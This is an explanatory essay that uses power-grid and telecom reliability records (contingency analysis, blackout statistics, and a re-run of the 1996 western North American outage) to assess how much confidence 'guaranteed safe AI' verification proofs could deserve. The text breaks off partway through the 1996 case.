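# What infrastructure failures show about model-based safety guarantees for AI

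## What do operators' models do, and what would a guarantee for AI add?

Model-based safety assurance uses a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings to justify believing the system is safe, rather than relying on testing alone. Engineers use it when testing the real system could do too much damage. For example, they compute whether a region's power grid would hold if it lost its main transmission line on a hot afternoon, instead of switching off the line to find out. Operators have run power grids and communication networks this way for decades. Large failures have been rare, and investigators have often found that the models left something out.

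In 2024 a group of computer scientists proposed a stricter form of the same assurance for advanced AI, called guaranteed safe AI. Software would use a mathematical model of the world to check an AI system's outputs against a formal statement of acceptable outcomes, and would pass only outputs that come with a proof or a proven bound. Some people see the record of grids and networks as encouragement for this plan, and others see it as a warning. Judging between these views requires knowing what the operators' models compute, which is much less than a guarantee.

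### Inside the control room

A grid is hard to run because generators must match demand from moment to moment and operators cannot simply send alternating current down a chosen line. Power divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance (their opposition to the current), according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's 2004 report on the blackout of August 14, 2003. When one line drops out, its power moves at once to the others. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and if it sags into a tree, it short-circuits and drops out too. A cascading failure is a chain of outages in which each loss overloads or trips the next component.

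Operators use the control room's models largely to keep such a chain from starting. NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017), guidance from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes these tools, which run in sequence.

Measurements come first. Instruments at substations report line flows, voltages and the positions of circuit breakers. The readings are noisy and some are missing, so a program called the state estimator looks for the one electrical state of the whole network that fits them best. That state consists of the size and phase angle of the voltage at every junction. The classical method is weighted least squares. The program chooses the state x that minimises

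Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is the i-th reading, σᵢ is the typical error of that instrument, and hᵢ(x) is the reading that the network model would produce if the true state were x. The network model therefore enters at the very first step. If it shows a line in service that is in fact out, the program fits good measurements to the wrong map.

The estimated state then feeds a power-flow model, which computes voltages and flows for any configuration of the network. The power flowing through a single line is roughly P = V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂)/X, where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its two ends, θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles, and X is the line's reactance. The program solves such equations for the whole network simultaneously. Contingency analysis then removes a component from the simulated network, solves the equations again, records any line above its rating or voltage outside its band, restores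 the component, and moves on to the next case.

If a simulated loss would breach a limit, the operator changes the real system before the loss can happen, mainly by raising some generators' output and lowering others'. NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017) lists the available actions, up to load shedding (deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the system). Software makes some of these adjustments. In a specification for the Texas market, ERCOT (2006), the state's grid operator, had the state estimator send its results to both the security analysis and the program that dispatches power plants at the lowest cost within network limits.

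The adjusting stops when the system meets the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single major component. Suppose three identical lines carry power from a group of plants to a city, and each can take 500 megawatts in an emergency. A transfer of 1,200 megawatts puts 400 on each line, but losing one line would put 600 on each of the other two, so the operator must limit the transfer to 1,000. If a line then fails, the other two carry 500 each, as planned, but the system no longer meets the criterion, because a second loss would put 1,000 megawatts on one line. The operator has to reduce the transfer to 500 and find the rest of the city's supply elsewhere. NERC policy at the time of the 2003 blackout allowed at most 30 minutes for this return to N-1, and later standards require a fresh assessment at least every 30 minutes. The criterion does not cover a second failure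 before the return is complete.

The Task Force noted that operators in a few areas hold to N-2, surviving two losses at once, for example around a dense city or where two lines share a tower that one lightning strike could take out. They do not do so everywhere because there are too many combinations. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 single losses, about 50 million pairs and some 167 billion triples, so engineers decide which combinations are plausible enough to simulate. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid enters an official "alert state" when a contingency from the operator's own list would cause a violation. ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency, has a method for classifying contingencies, handling factors that make one more likely, and drawing up the list.

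The tools also fail. Much of NERC's guidance covers what operators should do when measurements are missing or the programs do not reach a solution: use a neighbour's tools, run offline studies, send staff to critical substations. A NERC working group analysed 521 events that companies had voluntarily reported between October 2013 and April 2019, all involving energy management systems, the software suites that contain these tools.

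### Planning models, and networks that carry messages

Planners work years ahead, and one of their main questions is whether there will be enough power plants. They usually measure this with the loss-of-load expectation, which is the expected number of days or hours in a period when supply falls short of demand. For each hour t, a planning model computes the probability that available capacity Cₜ will be below demand Dₜ, and the expectation in hours is the sum, Σ P(Cₜ < Dₜ).

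A grid with ten 100-megawatt generators and a demand of 800 megawatts has a shortage only when at least three generators are out at once. If each is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the probability of a shortage is about 1.15 percent. If demand sits at that level for 200 hours a year, those hours add about 2.3 hours to the expected yearly hours of shortage. This result depends heavily on the assumption that outages are independent. If one cold spell can stop several plants together, the true figure is higher, perhaps much higher.

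Neither contingency analysis nor the loss-of-load expectation gives the probability of a large blackout. Contingency analysis gives a yes-or-no answer for each case on a list at the present moment, without a probability. The loss-of-load expectation is a probability-weighted forecast of supply adequacy that usually leaves out cascades through the transmission network.

Communication networks have counterparts to both. For planning, engineers have long used a formula that the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for the share of calls that find every circuit busy:

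B = (Aᴺ/N!) / Σₖ₌₀ᴺ (Aᵏ/k!)

Here N is the number of circuits and A is the number that callers would keep busy on average if there were no limit. With A = 2 and N = 5, about 3.7 percent of calls fail. To operate the network safely, engineers simulate the loss of each link or router and check that the remaining links can carry the rerouted traffic. Unlike in a grid, routing software chooses the paths. The spread of congestion therefore depends on software as well as physical law, so more of the safety argument depends on the software being correct.

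### What guaranteed safe AI asks for

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI in terms of three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how actions affect the surroundings, used to predict outcomes. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds compliance with the specification, relative to the world model.

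The definition then sets a condition on each part. The specification should encode the risks that society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, a bound on a probability, or a result that becomes reliable as computation grows. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible, it should err on the conservative side, so that it allows for every behaviour the real system can show. This last condition is the hardest to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the right level of detail depends on the use, so the model need not include everything, but it must not omit anything that turns out to matter.

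David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, also wrote the founding document of a British research programme with the same aim, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification: the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have gone unharmed had it done nothing must be below 10⁻⁴. He also states what separates a guarantee from a test. An evaluator who tries a finite set of questions on an AI system learns how often it misbehaves on those questions. The guarantee he wants has the form

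for every C in I: P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. No amount of sampling establishes a statement about every member of such a family, so it needs a proof. An AI system may search for that proof, since a small and simple program can check the result without trusting whoever found it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read. A standardised set of tests is at level 2. They consider guarantees strong from level 8, where it is at least possible to measure how much of the space of possibilities the verifier has not covered.

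All of this holds relative to the world model, and a footnote in the paper shows how model error limits confidence in the real system. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe for n steps, then the confidence that the real system stays safe is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every half hour takes 17,520 steps in a year. With ε at one in 100,000, even a flawless proof supports only about 84 percent confidence over that year. To match the sample specification's 10⁻⁴ over the year, ε would have to be near 6 in a billion. The formula gives a lower bound, and many model errors would do no harm. But at these numbers, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the model, so a better verifier would not reduce it.

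### Where the control room matches the framework, and where it does not

Each part has a counterpart in the control room. The network model, with its demand forecasts, serves as the world model. The line ratings, voltage bands and stability limits, applied under the N-1 criterion, serve as the safety specification. Contingency analysis stands where the verifier would stand. In the notation above, operators establish

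for every c in L: the computed flows and voltages after c stay within limits

where L is the contingency list.

The likeness is real, and the procedure is more than testing. It checks every case on its list, so it could be described as a proof by cases about a model at one moment. But L is finite and chosen, whereas I is infinite. The calculation also starts from a single estimated state, and nobody proves that every state compatible with the measurements would pass. The output is a forecast with no bound on its error. On the paper's ladder, the procedure is closer to level 2 than to level 8.

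The network model also falls well short of the coverage condition. It represents lines, transformers, generators and loads, but not the trees under the lines, faults in the control room's own software, or what a tired operator will do, all of which can affect whether the power stays on. Operators also read the model's results and decide what to do without any formal check on their decisions, whereas under guaranteed safe AI a verifier would check the controller before it could act.

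Operators have an advantage because they re-estimate the state from fresh measurements at least every half hour, so an error in the starting point has little time to grow. Under a guarantee over a long horizon, such an error has more time to grow unless the AI system is also verified repeatedly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest repeated verification as an option, along with monitors and backup controllers.

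Some grid failures happen because nobody simulated a particular pair of outages, though the model would have predicted the result correctly. A proof over all cases would cover that pair. Other failures happen because the model has a relay's setting wrong, or because a power line touches a tree branch that the model doesn't contain. A proof would rely on the same flawed model. A count of blackouts that combines both kinds of failure is therefore weak evidence for or against guaranteed safe AI.

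### Why power grids keep coming up

The proponents themselves invite the comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues single out securing critical infrastructure, including power grids and communication technology, as a particularly significant application. Their co-author Nora Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach is best suited to domains with solid science and without dominant chaotic dynamics. Her list of good fits includes control problems in electrical grids but not chatbots. Dalrymple names grid balancing and the allocation of 5G radio channels as possible early demonstrations. The programme's second thesis, written by Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, still lists grid dispatch, transmission planning and telecommunications, though its initial focus is now cybersecurity. Ammann also concedes there that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a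 power grid stable may not be tractable, and looks to learned certificates that are easier to check than to find.

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), published weeks after the blackout in Spain and Portugal, describes most concretely what a guarantee would add. Grid experts would state requirements such as a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power. An AI controller would have to prove that its actions keep those quantities within bounds under all operating conditions, provided that the real grid stays consistent with the model. There is some demand for such guarantees. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on coordinating car batteries and heat pumps with AI, system operators have not adopted the technique because it lacks safety guarantees.

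### Two readings of the record

The supporting reading is the view that long reliable operation with rare failures vindicates model-based assurance. At its strongest it runs as follows.

1. For decades operators have used models to keep grids and networks within safe limits, and large failures have stayed rare.
2. The models deserve much of the credit. With the same equipment and staff but no models, failures would have been far more common.
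3. In most large failures the method itself did not break down. People or software stopped applying it: data went missing, tools were out of service, or operators ran the system outside limits they already knew.
4. Where a model does fall short, safety margins, conservative assumptions and automatic fallbacks can absorb the error.
5. Guaranteed safe AI would apply the same method more strictly, with a proof in place of a list, to systems whose surroundings engineers can model about as well as they model a grid.

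It follows that a guarantee of this kind for AI deserves at least the trust that people already place in the grid.

Several of these premises have respectable support. For the third, NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists failure to operate within known safe limits among the factors common to the 2003 blackout and earlier large ones. For the second, Dalrymple and colleagues draw a parallel with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit a deeper theory of structures with later bringing failures below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is weaker than it looks because materials and inspection also improved over the same period. Modelling likewise shares the credit for the grid's reliability, since the Task Force attributed the rarity of blackouts to layers of defence that included surplus capacity, quick response and backup equipment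 as well as modelling studies.

The undermining reading is that the rare failures are exactly the cases a guarantee would need to exclude. Its strongest form also has five premises.

1. The most damaging failures have come largely from unmodelled conditions, meaning states of the world that the model omits or represents wrongly and that matter for safety.
2. A proof relative to a model cannot cover an unmodelled condition, so stricter proof leaves this cause of failure untouched.
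3. The harm is heavy-tailed: very large events are common enough to carry much of the total. A low failure rate is then compatible with most of the harm still to come, and a record without the worst event reveals little about its probability.
4. Engineers can restart a grid after a blackout and correct the model. A guarantee for advanced AI would have to exclude failures after which nobody could do either.
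5. People, markets and a capable AI system are harder to model than wires, and such a system may itself bring about states that nobody modelled.

It follows that the record gives no ground for trusting a guarantee against catastrophe, however well the method has served for ordinary operation.

The proponents accept part of this argument. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, which is half of the fifth premise, and they use this as a reason not to rely on tests. The second premise is close to the central objection in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length, that proofs are about simplified representations and never the world itself. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, as the 2024 paper also does, that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions that could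 be wrong, and that with a world model they are at least written down where others can inspect them. That seems right as a comparison between methods, but it does not answer the undermining reading, which is about how much confidence a guarantee deserves, because even the best available method can deserve too little confidence.

The supporting and undermining readings conflict most sharply over whether people stopped applying the method or the models left something out. Both sides can cite the same investigations. For example, NERC lists contact between lines and trees as another factor common to large blackouts. A supporter can say that the utility failed to trim its trees, so the model's assumptions went unenforced, while a critic can say that the model had no trees in it. Which description fits depends on whether "the model" means only the equations in the software or also the assumption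 that somebody keeps the ground under the lines clear. For guaranteed safe AI, the untrimmed tree is an unmodelled condition, because the definition requires a world model that covers everything relevant to the specification.

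## How reliable have grids and networks run on models been?

Large failures are rare, as both readings assume, but a few events account for a large part of the harm. The usual statistics don't show this because they are averages.

### The average customer's year

Utilities measure reliability mainly with the System Average Interruption Duration Index. They add up the time their customers spent without power in a year, leaving out interruptions of a few minutes, and divide by the number of customers. For the United States in 2024 the result was 11 hours, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), so power was available about 99.87 percent of the time. That was the most time without power in a decade, and nearly twice the average of the previous ten years.

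Major events, mainly Hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton, caused nearly nine of the 11 hours of outages in 2024, while such events caused an average of nearly four hours a year from 2014 to 2023. Outages from other causes are steadier, at about two hours per customer a year, which is 99.977 percent availability. State averages in 2024 ranged from under two hours in Arizona and Massachusetts to nearly 53 in South Carolina, where Helene's wind and floods damaged substations as well as lines.

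German customers lost power for an average of 10.5 minutes in 2025, down from 12.9 the year before, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German power cuts shrink to 10.5 minutes per customer* (2026). That is 99.998 percent availability. The figure comes from VDE FNN, the body that sets technical rules for the German grid, and excludes force majeure, as does the official index of the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2025). Including force majeure raises VDE FNN's totals from 12.9 to 14.9 minutes for 2024 and from 13.7 to 18 minutes for 2023. VDE FNN's international comparison puts the United States at 132 minutes, which is close to the two-hour figure and so probably excludes major events as well.

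Measured on roughly equal terms, an American customer goes without power for about 12 times as long as a German one. Operators in both countries run their main grids with the same kinds of models and the same N-1 criterion, so the models can hardly explain the gap. Local networks are a more likely cause, since German utilities have buried most of their low-voltage lines.

Reliability figures that leave out exceptional events help regulators compare the ordinary performance of utilities, but they omit the evidence that matters most for a question about catastrophes. In January 2026 arsonists cut the power to tens of thousands of homes in Berlin. The outage lasted five days, the city's longest since the Second World War, according to Clean Energy Wire. In a country with 50 million customers, five days without power for 50,000 of them adds 7.2 minutes to the average outage time per customer,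 about two thirds of Germany's figure for 2025. The headline figure excludes such an attack if statisticians class it as force majeure.

### Local wires and the bulk system

The averages also combine outages on the bulk power system, which consists of power plants and high-voltage lines, with outages on the distribution system, which carries power from substations to buildings. State estimation, contingency analysis and the loss-of-load expectation cover only the bulk system, so when a branch brings down a local distribution line, none of these models has failed.

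*Distribution system versus bulk power system* (Eto, LaCommare and colleagues, 2019) was the first study to separate the two systems' interruptions using US data. It used reports from 90 utilities, serving 45 percent of US customers, on where interruptions in 2014 had started. Distribution accounted for at least 94 percent of the minutes lost and 92 percent of the interruptions. The remaining 6 percent of minutes overstates the bulk system's share, because utilities draw the boundary at different voltages and some count fairly local lines as bulk. Among 27 utilities that drew it at about 69 kilovolts or higher, the bulk system's median share was 1 or 2 percent. The mean was just under 10 percent, so a few of these utilities must have had much larger shares.

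Six percent of two hours is about seven minutes a year, which would mean that the bulk system kept the average customer supplied 99.9986 percent of the time. If the share is 1 or 2 percent, the figure is at least 99.9995 percent. These figures are much better than the headline average and are the best that a supporter of model-based assurance can cite.

These figures come from a quiet period, however. Eto and colleagues found that the bulk system's share of outage minutes stayed at 6 or 7 percent from 2008 to 2014. Those years fall after the 2003 blackout and before February 2021, when extreme cold led operators, chiefly in Texas, to disconnect customers over a period of 70.5 hours. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) puts the energy customers went without in 2021's supply emergencies at 1,015.5 gigawatt-hours. North America used about 4.59 million gigawatt-hours that year, so the shortfall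 was equivalent to the entire continent losing power for 116 minutes. Ordinary bulk faults, at seven minutes a year, would take more than 16 years to cause an equal shortfall.

### Trends since 2020

NERC's yearly reports cover the bulk system specifically. They include a severity risk index, a daily score based on losses of customer load, generation and transmission. NERC's analysts have found that days scoring below 5 generally have little impact. The table combines the index with the hours in which operators ordered load shedding.

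| Year | Hours with load shedding | Average daily severity | Worst day's severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22.4 | 1.31 | 4.05 |
| 2021 | 70.5 | 1.47 | 26.09 |
| 2022 | 56.5 | 1.42 | 11.26 |
| 2023 | 0 | 1.29 | 4.19 |
| 2024 | 0.4 | 1.35 | 4.68 |

The average day in 2021 was 14 percent worse than in 2023, but the worst day was six times as bad. Only five of the 1,827 days scored above 5, and four of those fell during two winter cold spells. NERC also lists unserved energy for each year, but its entry for 2020, 828 gigawatt-hours, is probably a mistake. Spread over 22 hours, it would mean operators cut off an average of 37,000 megawatts, more than twice the rate of February 2021, in a year when no day scored above 5.

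North America's four large synchronised grids have a nearly spotless record on sudden losses of generation, but that record doesn't rule out other kinds of disaster. NERC requires each grid to withstand a sudden loss of a set size, based on the largest losses it could plausibly suffer. The largest sudden losses in the five years were 50 percent of that size in the Eastern and Texas grids, 88 percent in the Western grid and 96 percent in Québec. Texas still had the worst emergency of the period, in February 2021, because the problem was a shortage lasting days rather than a sudden loss.

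Transmission reliability has mostly improved. NERC's summary of the report, *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges*, describes outages as shorter and less severe, with faster restoration. In the Eastern and Québec grids, operators exceeded a critical operating limit for more than ten minutes only once in 2024, compared with a five-year average of 12. Part of that drop reflects a change in how one company counted breaches. It upgraded its tracking after a review in late 2018, its reported breaches rose sharply in 2019, and it has worked to reduce them since.

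Conventional power plants have become less dependable. NERC tracks their forced outage rate, roughly the share of capacity unavailable because of unplanned failures. The rate was 7.8 percent in 2023 and 7.7 percent in 2024. In 2025 it rose to 9.2 percent, against a historical norm of 7 to 8, according to the American Public Power Association's account of NERC's 2026 report. The same report describes the grid as reliable in 2025. Utility Dive quotes NERC as explaining that most large coal units are over 40 years old, and that neither they nor large combined-cycle gas plants were built to start and stop regularly, as some now must.

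This rise has a disproportionate effect on the risk of a shortage. In the earlier example of ten independent generators, a shortage occurs when at least three are out at once. Raising the outage rate from 7.7 to 9.2 percent, an increase of a fifth, raises the probability of a shortage from 3.6 to 5.7 percent, an increase of more than half. A planning model that still uses the old rate will miss this added risk, even before accounting for plants that fail together.

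Grids also face new patterns of demand. In February 2025 a transmission fault caused data centres on the Eastern grid to cut their own demand by 1,800 megawatts, and NERC's analysts now want more accurate models of such customers. Robb (2026), NERC's chief executive, testified in March that many operating measures look strong but that close calls such as Winter Storm Fern continue.

Less public data is available on the reliability of communication networks than on that of grids. American carriers must report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission, but the commission presumes those reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily compute availability as they can for electricity. NERC's event data include some communication failures that affected grid operators. Between 2020 and 2024, companies reported 231 failures of control-room software lasting more than 30 minutes.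 Problems at outside communication providers played a part in 13 of them, or 5.6 percent. That is two or three a year for the whole continent, but the count excludes outages for ordinary telephone and internet customers. The numerical evidence for either reading therefore comes mostly from grids.

### The sizes of blackouts

Researchers have studied the sizes of blackouts for more than two decades, mainly to find out how quickly large ones become rare. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) analysed 15 years of North American transmission blackouts and found that the distribution of sizes has a power-law tail, by several measures of size. This means that large blackouts become rare more slowly than extreme values of many other quantities, such as people's heights, where extremes are so rare that they contribute almost nothing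 to the total.

In a power-law tail, the probability that a blackout exceeds size x falls as x to the power −a:

P(size > x) = (x₀/x)ᵃ, for x above some threshold x₀

The exponent a determines how much large blackouts matter. If a is 1, blackouts ten times as large are ten times as rare, so those of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts do as much harm in total as those of 100 to 1,000. In general, each tenfold range of sizes does 10^(1−a) times the total harm of the range below it. When a is below 1, the larger ranges therefore do more harm, all the way up to the largest blackout the grid can have.

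*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects exponents from several countries. These appear to describe the probability density, which makes them one higher than a. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* supports this reading. It covers 646 North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002, about 34 a year, and finds a = 1 for power lost, which matches a published density exponent of 2.0. The table converts the figures on that basis.

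| Data | Measure of size | Density exponent | a | Harm of each tenfold range relative to the one below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–1998 | energy | 1.3 to 2.0 | 0.3 to 1.0 | 5.0 to 1.0 |
| North America | power | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New Zealand | energy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| China | energy | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Norway | power | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Europe, seven years | energy | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
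| Europe, seven years | power | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Nearly all of these values are at or below 1. A pure power law with such an exponent has no finite mean. Real blackouts have a finite mean because a grid cannot lose more load than it carries, but the largest possible events largely determine that mean. Better statistical methods give somewhat higher exponents. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) measures size by the number of customers affected. It notes that a naive fit to all the data gives an exponent between 0 and 1, while methods that concentrate on the tail clearly indicate a finite mean and therefore an exponent above 1.

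An exponent slightly above 1 makes a reasonable worked example. The blackouts above size x have an average size of a/(a − 1) times x. The largest fraction p of all blackouts starts at the size x₀ · p^(−1/a). Multiplying the fraction by its average size and dividing by the average of all blackouts gives its share of the total harm:

share of the largest fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

If a is 1.2 and the threshold is 100 megawatts, one blackout in 100 exceeds about 4,600 megawatts, and this top 1 percent causes 0.01^(1/6), or about 46 percent, of all the harm. If a were 3, one in 100 would exceed only about 460 megawatts, and the top 1 percent would cause about 5 percent of the harm. The average would then be a fair guide to the whole record, because no single event could change it much.

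The formula has no upper limit on blackout size, so it somewhat overstates the share of harm done by the largest 1 percent of blackouts. If no blackout can exceed North America's average consumption in 2024, about 550,000 megawatts, that share is still about 35 percent when a is 1.2. The calculation also treats harm as proportional to the power lost, but a blackout of a whole region probably does more harm per megawatt than a local one, because neighbours cannot help and restarting takes longer.

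In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) examined NERC's data for the Eastern and Western grids separately. In the Western grid, average blackout size varied greatly from year to year, and large blackouts carried more risk than medium ones. A heavy-tailed distribution of blackout sizes would produce both results.

A heavy tail also makes the average hard to measure. For any a up to 2 the variance is infinite, so one new event can shift an average computed from many years of data. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) proposes using the logarithm of cost, because the logarithm of a power-law quantity has an exponential distribution, which has finite variance. When a is 1.2, the average of the logarithms corresponds to a blackout about 2.3 times the threshold,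 whereas the ordinary average is six times the threshold. The logarithmic figure is much easier to estimate because it gives the largest events less weight. This makes it suitable for a utility that wants to know whether it is improving, but not for measuring total harm.

### Doubts about the tail, and about the trend

The power law describes only the largest events well. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that it covered 15 percent of events when measured by energy not supplied and less than 10 percent when measured by power lost, and the paper warns that the short span of the data may have affected the fits. This weakens the claim that one law governs blackouts of every size, but it weakens the conclusion about harm less. If only the largest 15 percent of blackouts follow the law, the top 1 percent of all blackouts makes up the top fifteenth of that tail and,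 with a = 1.2, causes about 64 percent of the tail's harm.

The quality of the data is a more serious problem. Most of the North American work relies on emergency reports, which companies file only for the largest interruptions. Fisher, Eto and LaCommare (2013) point out in *Understanding Bulk Power Reliability* that the reporting systems were designed for real-time notification, not for studying trends. The sources are also incomplete and inconsistent with each other. If companies failed to report moderately large blackouts more often than huge ones, the true tail is steeper than the fitted one and a is higher.

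The same flaw makes it hard to tell whether large blackouts have become rarer. In NERC's records for 1984 to 2006, their frequency did not fall, despite decades of work on preventing them. But reporting became mandatory partway through the period covered by the trend studies, and Eto and colleagues note that better compliance could explain an apparent worsening. It could also hide a real decline, so although nobody has shown a decline, the data are too poor to rule one out.

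The transmission operator Austrian Power Grid lists four full or partial blackouts in Europe between June 2024 and July 2025: one across Dalmatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and Albania; one in Spain and Portugal; one in North Macedonia; and one in Czechia. Spain and Portugal lost their entire load, 31,100 megawatts. Four events in 13 months could be a chance cluster, so they don't settle the question either.

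Researchers also disagree about what causes the tail, which affects how much improving the models could help. In a 2004 paper, Carreras and his co-authors reported that their blackout data resembled a sandpile model, in which added grains usually do little but occasionally set off a slide of any size. They proposed that grids are self-organised in a similar way. Growing demand would use up spare capacity until a blackout prompted new investment, and this cycle would keep bringing the grid back to its limits. If that is right, operators may use a better model to run the grid closer to those limits, and the large blackouts would remain.

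*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* attributes the heavy tail of blackout sizes to city sizes instead. When a cascade splits the network into islands, the number of people affected depends mainly on the largest city in the island that loses power. City sizes follow a power law, so blackout sizes do too. If this is right, better models could make blackouts rarer, but the sizes of the remaining ones would have the same heavy tail. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect better modelling alone to reduce the share of blackouts that are very large.

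### What an average can support

A low average is good evidence about ordinary operation. In a quiet year, the bulk system interrupts the typical American customer's power for a few minutes. The supporting reading is correct that this is a success for the way operators run the system, whatever part the models played. The undermining reading is also correct that the harm is heavy-tailed. Evidence from several countries supports this for the bulk system, though the exact exponent is uncertain.

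A long-run average puts some limit on how often catastrophes can happen. If the long-run loss from the bulk system were really seven minutes per customer per year, a blackout that left every customer without power for ten hours could happen at most about once every 86 years on average, because more frequent blackouts would by themselves raise the average above seven minutes.

However, nobody observes the long-run average. With 34 blackouts a year above a threshold of 100 megawatts and a = 1.2, one in 1,000 exceeds about 31,600 megawatts, slightly more than Spain and Portugal lost. Blackouts above that size happen about once in 29 years and cause 32 percent of the long-run harm, or about 17 percent with the cap on size. A 15-year record has a 60 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case its average will be too low.

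Even knowing the average outage time per customer exactly would give far less assurance than guaranteed safe AI is meant to provide. Dalrymple's sample specification requires a probability of harm below one in 10,000. The average alone could show that the yearly chance of a ten-hour general blackout is that low only if the long-run average were under four seconds per customer per year.

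## What did the models say before large failures?

Investigators can't explain a failure from averages, but they can often reconstruct it by loading the state of the grid just before a blackout into the operators' model, running the same sequence of equipment losses, and comparing the prediction with the recordings. A proof would remove only some causes of failure, so we need to distinguish four kinds of fault.

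| Fault | What went wrong | Would a proof relative to the model have helped? | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | The equations or settings misdescribe how the system behaves | No, because the proof inherits the error | Undermining |
| Wrong data | The equations are sound, but the calculation starts from a false picture of the system | Only if the proof also covers the true state | Mostly undermining |
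| Uncovered case | The model would have predicted the failure, but the specification did not require anyone to run that case | Yes | Supporting |
| Ignored warning | Somebody had a correct prediction of trouble, and nobody acted on it | Yes, if no action can go ahead without the proof | Supporting |

The 1989 Quebec blackout and the 2011 blackout in Arizona and Southern California are cases of a wrong model. Planners' studies in Quebec had left out the currents that a solar storm drove through the grid, and studies before the 2011 blackout had left out lower-voltage lines. The 2003 blackout involved wrong data, because a regional coordinator's state estimator had the wrong status for a line.

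Wrong data is the least clear-cut of the four, because a supporter can blame it on poor upkeep that better discipline would fix. But a proof depends on the same data. It can account for noisy instruments by covering every state close to the estimate, but it won't cover a circuit breaker that is open when the database lists it as closed, unless somebody anticipated that error too.

Most large failures involve several faults. One way to separate their effects is to suppose that just one had been corrected and check whether the model would then have predicted the failure.

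### Western North America, 10 August 1996

On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into four disconnected islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt reconstructed the event in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999). All three worked at the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest.

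On a hot Saturday, large amounts of power were flowing south from Canada and the upper Columbia River to California. Two 500-kilovolt lines had already failed. At 15:42:37 another, carrying 1,300 megawatts, sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to neighbouring lines and loaded some smaller ones to as much as 115 percent of their ratings. About five minutes later a faulty relay disconnected one of these, and another sagged into a tree. From 15:47:37 thirteen generators at the McNary power plant tripped one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power began to swing back and forth between the north and south of the grid, and 75 seconds later the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

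Such swings are normal in themselves. Generators at opposite ends of long lines behave somewhat like weights joined by springs, and any jolt sets them moving against each other. Each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times the size of the one before, where ζ is the damping ratio, so swings die away if ζ is positive and grow if it is negative.

Kosterev and colleagues first used the standard model, a database that the western utilities had assembled for their planning and operating studies. They entered the actual flows before the event and the sequence of losses, and the simulated swings died away. In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of the consultancy Powertech Labs put the standard model's damping at 8.1 percent, which makes each swing 40 percent smaller than the last. In the recordings, damping was near zero at first and fell to −7.6 percent just before the break-up,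 a level at which each swing is about 60 percent larger than the last. The simulated voltages did not sag as the real ones had, and the simulated dip in frequency was 60 percent as large as the recorded one.

The re-run shows that the model itself was wrong. The N-1 criterion did not require anyone to study the loss of several lines and thirteen generators within about six minutes, but when the engineers simulated exactly that case, the model predicted a stable grid. A longer contingency list would therefore not have helped, and a proof that used this model to cover every sequence of losses would have classified this one as safe.

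To reproduce the event, they had to make five changes:

1. **The direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles.** The standard model gave it two terminals and simplified controls that held its power constant. The real line had four terminals, with old and new converters that behaved differently. As the surrounding voltage fell, its power began to swing too, and this made the swings in the rest of the grid worse.
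2. **Automatic generation control.** This system raises output at selected plants after a loss. Engineers usually leave it out of studies of fast events. On the day, it raised output mainly on the upper Columbia and so put more power on lines that were already under strain.
3. **Large steam turbines.** The standard model assumed that they would produce more power as soon as the frequency fell. Many take minutes to respond. Removing the assumed response brought the simulated frequency very close to the recorded one.
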